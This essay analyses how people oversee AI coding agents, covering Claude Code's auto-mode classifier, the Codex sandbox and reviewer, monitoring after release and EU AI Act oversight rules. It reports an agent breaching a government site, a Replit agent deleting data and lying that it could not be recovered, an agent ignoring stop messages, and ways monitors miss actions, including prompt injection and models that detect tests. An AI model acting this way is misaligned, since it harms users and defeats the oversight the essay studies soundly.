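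On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. This extends the change beyond programming, to work where there is even less evidence about how people supervise agents. In Claude Code, the default no longer depends on the user's plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code start in auto mode from version 2.1.283, unless a user or administrator sets another mode.

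In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. When it blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

Auto mode gives someone who used to read every prompt less control over individual actions. But it adds a check for someone who had let the agent run Python without approval, because it sets aside rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.

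Codex still sends approval requests to the user by default, but it makes fewer of them. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that Codex can edit files in the project folder without asking but has no network access. It asks when it needs to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's documentation lists an automated reviewer as an optional setting.

| Mode | What goes ahead without review | Who decides on the rest |
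|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual | Reading files in the working folders, and a few other actions | The user |
| Claude Code, auto (default) | Actions exempt from the classifier | The classifier |
| Claude Code, bypass | Nearly everything | The user, for a few exceptions |
| Codex, default | Work inside the sandbox | The user |
| Codex, Auto-review | Work inside the sandbox | A second agent |
| Codex, Full Access | Everything | Nobody |

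Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the difference with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The automated reviewer handled the other 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, the agent found a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of 3. Even then, about 93% of the actions would have gone ahead without anyone approving them.

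### Did automated approval reduce harm?

Among the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). A model graded the sessions on two scales from 0 to 10. On the severity scale, 0 meant a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that a deletion the user ordered would not count as the agent's mistake.

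Serious harm meant a score of at least 7, but Anthropic found a gap in the same direction at every severity level it tested.

Users chose their own mode, and this alone could produce such a gap. Auto mode was still a research preview, so its users had opted in early. A careful developer might use auto mode for routine work and switch to manual approval before touching a production database. Her manual sessions would then include more production accidents even if both modes were equally safe.

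The rate of harm among flagged sessions also depends on how many sessions are flagged. Suppose, using invented counts, that manual and auto mode had the same total number of sessions, and that 63 in each mode involved serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, as Anthropic found, even though harm was equally common in both modes. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode or what share of all sessions they were.

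It is also unclear how often users in the "manual" sessions were asked for approval. Nearly half of command-line users had a rule that let almost any command through, so some of the harmful actions may never have produced a prompt. The comparison would still describe manual approval as people practised it, but it would be weak evidence about users who read every request.

The model that graded the sessions was similar to the classifier, so it may have missed some of the same harmful commands that the classifier allowed. That would make auto mode seem safer than it was. Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with the grades. It also used only accounts that had opted in to sharing data for training and analysis, which probably excluded many companies with confidential code.

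The result is mildly reassuring, since a serious failure of auto mode might well have shown up in these sessions. But it is not good evidence that switching to auto mode would cut a given user's accidents by more than half. The August change allows a better comparison, because the default changed on some plans while auto mode stayed opt-in on others for a while. Anthropic could compare serious harm in all sessions, flagged or not, before and after 14 August on both sets of plans. Graders who don't know which mode was used could assess a random sample of the sessions.

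### What the setting no longer shows

In the February study, everyone started with manual approval, so a user on full auto-approve had usually turned it on. Now a user can be in auto mode without having chosen it. Suppose that 25% of users prefer automatic approval, 15% prefer manual approval and 60% never change a setting. Then 25% of users would have automatic approval if manual approval were the default, and 85% would have it if auto mode were the default, even though nobody had changed their mind about the agent.

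Someone other than the user may also have chosen the setting. The company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Omarchy, a version of the Linux operating system, starts Codex with the automated reviewer switched on, according to Starry Hope's *How to Use OpenAI Codex on Omarchy* (2026). A usage log could record the same setting for an employee who would rather approve each action and a colleague who would turn off every check.

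Researchers can now learn more from users who change the default than from those who keep it. A user who goes back to manual approval, or turns off the classifier as well, has made a choice, though trust isn't necessarily the reason. At the payroll company Gusto, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions from mid-May. A developer who finds such blocks irritating might switch to bypass mode, which in a log would look like growing trust.

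To continue the February measurements, researchers would need to report manual, automated and bypassed approval separately and record who set the mode. Combining the last two would be misleading because software checks the agent's actions when approval is automated, but almost nothing checks them when it is bypassed.

### Is it enough to be able to intervene?

Anthropic argued in its February study that oversight should depend on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, and that rules shouldn't require them to approve every action. The argument has some force, because Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Vorwerck (2026) also points out in *Running auto mode in production* that approving each step becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

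But a stop button alone does not put anyone in a position to intervene. Somebody has to be watching, understand what is happening and have time to act, and the stop has to work. The chance of preventing a harmful action is therefore

P(prevented) = P(watching) × P(understanding) × P(enough time) × P(stop works)

where each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. If each is 80%, the person prevents only 41% of the harm. If any of them is zero, the other three make no difference.

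#### Somebody is watching

In June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to files on a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The model had been researching public medical spending during the company's internal training and evaluation. OpenAI learned of this only in August, when it reviewed earlier training incidents after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address.

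The access took place on 18 June, so at least six weeks passed before OpenAI knew about it, and twelve before Australia did. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese acknowledged that the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach either. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response.

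OpenAI could presumably have halted the model at any time, but nobody there knew of a reason to. The company has since added real-time monitoring that raises an alarm when a model under test makes unauthorised contact with the internet. OpenAI reported a later incident to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits 'not good enough' response to Australia government hacks*. A new policy of notifying people early may have shortened the delay as much as the monitoring did.

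This agent had no ordinary user, but agents in everyday use also work unwatched. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents in auto mode overnight, and its engineers review the finished work in the morning. Overnight, the engineers have almost no chance of stopping a bad action while it happens. They depend on the automated check, on limits they set in advance, and on any damage still being repairable in the morning.

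A record of the agent's actions can partly make up for this, if somebody reads it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited what their agents did. The others could inspect the finished code but might have no easy way to find out what else the agent had read, sent or deleted.

#### She understands what is happening

Watching an agent is little help if the user can't tell good work from bad. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found large changes hard to review, 51% had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code, and 58% found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents. Running several agents at once makes this harder, because the user has to remember what each is supposed to be doing.

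Users often depend on the agent's own account of its work, which can be false. In July 2025, an investor was building a prototype with an agent from the software company Replit. He had set limits and written the important ones in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and created 4,000 fake user records. When the investor asked whether the data could be recovered, the agent falsely told him it couldn't. The student essay *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells the case from a report in Fortune.

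The investor was present and careful, and he had already begun to trust the agent less. He asked about recovery after the deletion, when stopping the agent could no longer prevent it. But if he had believed the agent's answer, he might have given up on data he could still save. After an accident, a user needs a way to check the damage without relying on the agent, such as looking directly at the database or its backups.

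Huang argues that the deeper problem is the level at which people give permission. A user asks for a result, such as a working database, while the product checks individual operations. Each operation can look reasonable even when together they lead to something nobody would have authorised, and a record of 47 approvals doesn't show that combined result.

Automated approval could have the same weakness if it considers each action separately. It can also miss actions entirely. The Codex reviewer checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues don't present it as a guarantee, and they warn that a model hiding its intentions could make such a request look harmless or act unreviewed inside the sandbox. In their tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible.

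Even when software checks every action, a person following the whole session might notice that a series of permitted steps is adding up to something wrong. But she would have to keep the purpose of the work in mind, and reading a stream of commands doesn't guarantee that she will.

#### There is still time

Some damage happens too fast for anyone to stop. Suppose a user looks at the agent every g minutes. A harmful action becomes irreversible w minutes after its first visible sign, and she needs s minutes to understand it and press stop. To prevent the harm, she has to look during the first w − s minutes. If the action starts at a random point between two looks, her chance of doing so is

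P(enough time) = (w − s)/g

or 100% if w − s is longer than g. With a look every ten minutes, half a minute to react and a deletion that takes two minutes, the chance is 15%. A developer who glances at one of five agents every two minutes gets back to each of them every ten minutes, so she would be in this position with all five.

The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, so most turns would begin and end between two such looks. For ordinary edits this hardly matters, because the user can read the changes afterwards and reject them. A backup that she can restore for a day raises w in the formula from two minutes to 1,440, which gives her time to repair damage that the agent caused while she was in a meeting. An email to a customer has a w of almost zero, so watching won't help once the agent starts to send it.

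Software has an advantage over a person watching because it can check an action before it begins. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to end processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. According to Anthropic, auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A person watching the screen might have had only seconds to stop them. But this is one success that the company chose to publish, and it doesn't show how often auto mode misses similar commands.

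#### The stop works

A researcher at Meta met the first two conditions and still couldn't stop her agent promptly. According to Huang, she had given OpenClaw access to her email and asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but told it "don't take action until I tell you to." The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and it began deleting messages in bulk. She noticed and sent several stop messages from her phone, but the agent kept deleting emails until she terminated the process by hand.

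A stop message works only if the agent reads and obeys it, and this agent had already lost an instruction. Terminating the process doesn't require the agent's cooperation. If she had been unable to do that, she could have watched every deletion without preventing any of them. A product that lets people follow an agent from a phone should therefore also let them terminate its process from the phone.

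The product's maker and its users can test this safely by starting a long, harmless task, pressing stop halfway through and counting how many more actions the agent completes. The count should include any actions that were already queued or handed to subagents, because stopping only the main agent may leave those running.

### Preparing for an intervention

Whether an intervention succeeds depends largely on what happens before the agent starts work. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Observability makes it more likely that somebody notices and understands a problem, and reversibility gives that person more time to act. Bounds reduce the number of problems that require intervention, since an agent without access to the customer database can't delete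 it.

Developers already take some of these precautions. In the same survey, 53% restricted their agents' access and 50% required an extra human review for high-risk changes. But these limits often leave gaps. For example, Codex's default sandbox blocks the network, but OpenAI notes that the agent may still read files containing access keys elsewhere on the machine.

Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, which is a useful safeguard for unattended work. If this happens overnight, the agent can wait for an answer without doing further damage. But when the developer comes back, she has to judge an action in a session she hasn't followed, after the classifier has blocked several others. The command alone would be a poor basis for that decision. She would also need to see what the agent was trying to achieve, what the classifier blocked and why.

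Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when Claude makes high-stakes changes to production systems. Under the old default, a developer who forgot that advice still saw a prompt before a dangerous command ran, though she might have approved it without reading it. Now she has to recognise the stakes in advance and switch to manual approval.

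## What should be monitored after an agent is released?

Anthropic can learn whether developers switch back to manual approval for risky work only by studying the released product. The Claude Code pattern depends partly on habits that people formed over months, and no one in a pre-release test has used the product for 750 sessions. Anthropic therefore calls for monitoring after release as well as testing before it.

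Suppose a company hires 200 developers to try its agent for two weeks before launch. The trial may accurately measure how often newcomers refuse a command, but it won't show what the same people do in their fifth month, when some have turned off the prompts and others run three agents at once. If the company changes the default after launch, as Anthropic did in August 2026, the results may no longer apply even to newcomers.

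*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons to keep measuring agents after release. The report, written for the American standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. A model can respond differently to the same input, so a test may miss behaviour that appears in use. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently outside tests.

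Companies should still test before release whether the stop key works and whether the agent asks about missing rules. But they need to monitor use after release to learn whether people keep watching the agent once it is familiar.

### Studying usage without reading conversations

Conversations with an agent can contain passwords, customer records and trade secrets, and there are far too many for staff to read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic studies them automatically, with a tool that Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Applied to the shop developer's session, it would work roughly like this:

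- **Describe:** Software counts simple facts, such as the number of turns. A language model answers set questions about the session and leaves out private details. It might record the task as "fix a failing price test".
- **Group:** Another model turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An algorithm then groups descriptions with similar numbers.
- **Discard small groups:** The tool drops any group with too few accounts or conversations.
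- **Label:** A language model gives each remaining group a title and a short summary, again without private details.
- **Check:** A model reads the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

An analyst can compare the groups by the recorded facts without reading the developer's conversation. To test the method, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. The tool identified the correct categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

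That is good evidence that the tool can identify topics, but weaker evidence about oversight, because recognising a conversation about web development is easier than telling whether a user stopped the agent to correct a mistake or to add something she forgot. Companies should therefore report accuracy separately for each question they ask about a session. Software can count the interruptions directly, without interpreting them.

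Cost is a small obstacle, since Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analyzing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. They consider competition a more serious obstacle because rivals can learn about a company's customers from its usage data.

#### What minimum group sizes hide

In its study of agents on the public API, Anthropic excluded groups of actions that had too few tool calls or too few customers. The limit on customers can hide something that happens very often. Suppose the minimum is 50 customers, and ten hospitals have agents that change medication doses 100,000 times a month. These actions would never appear in the results, because only ten customers perform them. (Both the minimum and the hospitals are invented.)

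Unusual and dangerous uses probably have few customers at first, so the minimum number of customers required for a group of actions to appear in Anthropic's chart may have excluded some of them. This makes one of Anthropic's more reassuring findings, that few groups combined high risk with high autonomy, less certain.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse or prove that a behaviour never occurs. It also covers only conversations, so it misses the harm if an agent sends the wrong invoice and nobody mentions it afterwards.

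For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. This version of the tool can find rarer problems, but it intrudes more on users' privacy, and its detailed results can't be made public. Anthropic used the tool for safety monitoring in October 2024, when it released a model that could operate a computer, because it didn't expect to foresee every risk.

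Even the more protective version carries some risk. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that private information can still leak through layered privacy protections. The tests used a local copy and synthetic medical conversations.

Outside researchers have also begun to use the tool. In Anthropic's pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR, each group designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. METR's study used Claude Code sessions. The groups received aggregate findings, so they presumably couldn't check Claude's classifications against the original conversations.

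#### Studying tools instead of users

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried a method that doesn't need conversations. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. They came from public collections of tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. Digital Watch's *Software development dominates AI agent tool usage* summarises the study's three categories as tools that read data, help analyse it, or change something, and reports a growing shift towards the last kind.

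Counting the tools in public collections can reveal new risks across many companies' agents without exposing anyone's work. If the number of payment tools suddenly rose, a regulator would know where to look next. But the count can't measure oversight, because a payment tool works the same way whether or not a person approves each payment. Public collections also leave out tools that companies build for their own use.

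### Joining requests into sessions

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code because it runs the product. On its public API, it receives separate requests from software that other companies run. Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on Claude. The agent sends one request to choose a flight, another to fill in the payment form, and a third to write to the customer. A request can include earlier messages, which help Anthropic judge the action in that request, but Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same session.

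Without that link, Anthropic can't measure most of what matters about supervision. If the customer presses stop after the agent fills in the payment form, Anthropic never receives the next request, so it may be unable to tell whether the customer stopped the agent or the agent finished its work.

The travel company could supply the link by attaching the same random label to every request in a session and using a new label for the next session. The label wouldn't need to include the customer's name, but Rao and colleagues cite a warning by Chan and others that the times and details of an agent's activities can still identify a user. Rao and colleagues also report that such identifiers for agents are not yet standardised or mature.

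It might be safer for the travel company to count how many turns its customers interrupted and how many irreversible actions its agents took, then report those totals without sharing the sessions. *AI Agent Autonomy* shows that the records of a company using an agent can support this kind of analysis. Jellyfish joined turns into sessions for that report using data that Claude Code produces for the companies using it. But companies can only count what they record, and only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions.

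No single company has all the information needed to monitor an agent. According to the AI Agent Index, an agent's developer often controls only some of the agent's inputs and processes, and most agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. In the travel example, Anthropic has the requests, the travel company has the session, and the customer may be the only one who knows the ticket is for the wrong day. Rao and colleagues add that companies may need consent to share activity logs legally, because the logs can contain personal data.

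### What to measure

One participant in the NIST workshops said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. One of these, human factors, covers how people interact with a system. Workshop participants raised a wide range of problems with human factors, and the category came up relatively more often in the workshops than in published research. Rao and colleagues think this may mean researchers have neglected the subject.

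Five measures would help show whether people still supervise agents effectively:

| Measure | What it would show | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per minute and per turn, by approval setting and experience | Whether people step in more, or just have longer turns and fewer prompts | People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to mistakes |
| Stops by the agent compared with stops by the person | Who notices that the work needs human input | The agent's share rises if people stop watching |
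| Delay between an error and its correction | Whether people catch mistakes sooner | Errors that nobody corrects have no delay |
| Irreversible actions with nobody watching | How often a person had no chance to prevent harm | Somebody may be present but not paying attention |
| Share of harmless test prompts caught | Whether people recognise danger | People who refuse everything score perfectly |

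#### Why interruptions need to be split

A single average can point in the wrong direction. Suppose a product has 1,000 turns in the week before a new default and 1,000 in the week after, with these invented results:

| Approval setting | Interrupted before | Interrupted after |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 16 of 800 turns (2%) | 2 of 200 turns (1%) |
| Automatic | 40 of 200 turns (20%) | 120 of 800 turns (15%) |
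| **All turns** | **56 of 1,000 (5.6%)** | **122 of 1,000 (12.2%)** |

The overall interruption rate more than doubles, even though people interrupt less often under each setting, because most turns have moved to the setting with more interruptions. If the company published only the bottom row, readers might conclude that its users had become more vigilant.

#### Stops and delays

On the most complex tasks, Cosmic's figures imply that Claude Code made about 70% of the stops and users the rest. If that share rose to 80%, the agent might be asking better questions, or people might be looking at the screen less. To find out which, researchers would need to check how many turns went wrong in a random sample that nobody stopped.

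Measuring how long users take to correct an agent's error could help detect learning that doesn't show up in interruption rates, because experienced users may correct as many mistakes as newcomers, but sooner. A model could mark the agent's first wrong action and the stop or message that corrected it, and researchers could check a sample by hand from users who had agreed to share their sessions.

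The share of all errors that people correct within ten minutes would be a better measure than the average delay, which omits errors they never notice. If people correct four of ten errors after one minute each and never notice the other six, the average delay is only one minute, even though they corrected just 40% of the errors within ten minutes.

The same measure applies to organisations that run agents. AISI reports that it discovered unauthorised actions by agents it was testing when its general security monitoring flagged suspicious traffic on 28 July 2026. It had no system built to watch the test in real time, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, and is now introducing constant monitoring.

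#### Irreversible actions with nobody watching

Anthropic has not published how many of the irreversible actions on its API had no person involved. If people were absent from these actions as often as from tool calls in general (27%), about 2,200 of the roughly 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample would have had no person involved. But the published averages are also consistent with a number close to zero or close to 8,000.

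NIST lists reversibility, ease of observation and the agent's discretion as possible ways to classify agent tools. These need to be considered together, because an irreversible action is more concerning when the agent chooses it unprompted and nobody can see it happen.

A product would also need to define watching. It could count a person as present if she approved the action or used the session's window in the previous minute. This would miss someone who reads without touching the keyboard and include someone who clicks without reading. Continuous tracking would be intrusive, so the product could determine whether she was present on her own computer and report only the total.

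#### Planted tests

Planted tests are the most direct measure of whether people recognise danger. A product could show consenting users an alarming command that doesn't run, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. For users in auto mode, it could show a simulated action in the session instead of a prompt.

The tests could be rare. If people catch about 14% of planted commands, 500 tests would give an estimate accurate to around three percentage points. A product with 400,000 sessions would need to plant a command in one of every 800. Estimating the rate as precisely for each of four levels of user experience would take 2,000 tests, or one in every 200 sessions. The product should also plant safe commands that look unusual, for comparison.

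### Which actions should require a person's approval?

Anthropic wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require people to approve every action. The company thinks it is too early to prescribe a particular way of supervising agents.

The experiment with paid testers supports the case against having users approve every action. The February study supports it less strongly, because it doesn't measure whether approving fewer individual actions leads to more or less harm. The Tesla drivers showed that people's habits are a poor guide to what is safe.

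#### The case for mandatory approval

An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues against requiring approval for every action, but says high-impact actions should need additional approval. For example, an agent could free up space on a laptop by itself, while an action involving sensitive data might need a person's permission. The reviewer would need enough context, the authority to refuse and a realistic chance to stop the action. If a company can't guarantee that it can reverse a change, the article recommends stricter approval, running a simulation first, or making the change in stages.

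Mitchell and colleagues took a stronger position in a 2025 paper that Anthropic cites, arguing that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because the risk grows with autonomy.

The strongest reason to require approval for irreversible actions is that stopping the agent afterwards can't undo them. Software can check these actions beforehand, but it also makes mistakes. Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. If the hidden text misled both the agent and the software checking it, a person's review might be the only safeguard left.

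Mandatory approval would also make it clearer who is responsible. The Infosecurity Magazine article recommends recording who or what started a task, what authority the agent used, what it changed, and whether a person intervened. Someone investigating an accident could then see whether a reviewer made a bad decision or never had the chance to decide.

#### Objections and interests

In Anthropic's test, requiring a person's approval would have added little to the protection the software already provided. But people might do much better if they saw approval prompts only for irreversible actions, instead of dozens in a session. An experiment could test this by comparing the two arrangements with the same planted commands.

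Regulators would also have to define which actions count as irreversible. The harm from deleting a file depends on whether a backup exists, which the agent may not know. An agent could also cause harm through several steps that each look reversible. These problems would make a rule harder to write, though products that approve actions automatically already have to make similar distinctions.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in whether approvals become mandatory. It promoted auto mode as a way to run "longer tasks with fewer interruptions", and mandatory approvals could make that feature harder to sell. Customers who want agents to work overnight may share that interest. This doesn't refute the company's argument, but regulators should not have to rely on its own studies to settle the question.

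A regulator could reconcile the two positions by letting people supervise reversible work however they liked and requiring approval only for a short list of irreversible actions. It would still need evidence that both arrangements work. If people caught only 10% of dangerous actions planted as a test, they could hardly intervene effectively, whatever controls the product gave them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

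The European Union's AI Act mostly requires that people be able to oversee a system and step in, but for one kind of system it requires human confirmation before anyone acts. These duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement.

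The shop developer's agent would not count as high-risk just because it writes code, but an agent that ranks job applicants, like the one in the experiment by Li and colleagues, probably would. An employer that adapted a general-purpose agent to rank applicants might also take on the legal duties of a provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name.

#### Article 14: human oversight

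Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* says that the system must enable its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anything unexpected
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output too readily
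- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use that output, or override or reverse it
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

Requiring a safe state goes further than requiring a stop button. Suppose an agent is moving customer records between two databases when someone presses stop. If it halts immediately, the records may be split between the two. To stop safely, the agent might have to finish the move or undo it.

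Making users aware of automation bias may help less, since few participants in the experiment by Li and colleagues noticed a problem after only a general notice. Users might still be unable to resist overreliance after a provider warns them about it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act emphasises risks that remain after the provider has met the act's other requirements. Those requirements include risk management, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns against treating a human overseer as a "panacea" that makes other precautions unnecessary.

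EU law requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a person recognised from camera footage, before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate. Legislators thus made prior approval mandatory for this high-stakes use, but not for every irreversible action.

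#### Articles 26 and 72: users and providers after release

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system in their work, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. An employer would probably not meet this requirement if it put one untrained assistant in charge of twenty recruitment agents and gave that person no power to halt them.

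Article 26, as adopted in 2024, also requires deployers to monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and inform the provider. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Those logs could supply the session records that a model provider lacks.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers where available. Providers must use this data to judge whether the system still meets the act's requirements. Those requirements include human oversight under Article 14, so a provider should have to examine whether people can still oversee the system after months of use. Article 72 doesn't prescribe a way to measure this, but a provider could use planted tests and count the irreversible actions that nobody watched.

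The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An employer that starts using an agent in early 2027 to rank job applicants will therefore have no duty under Article 26 to appoint a qualified overseer until that December.
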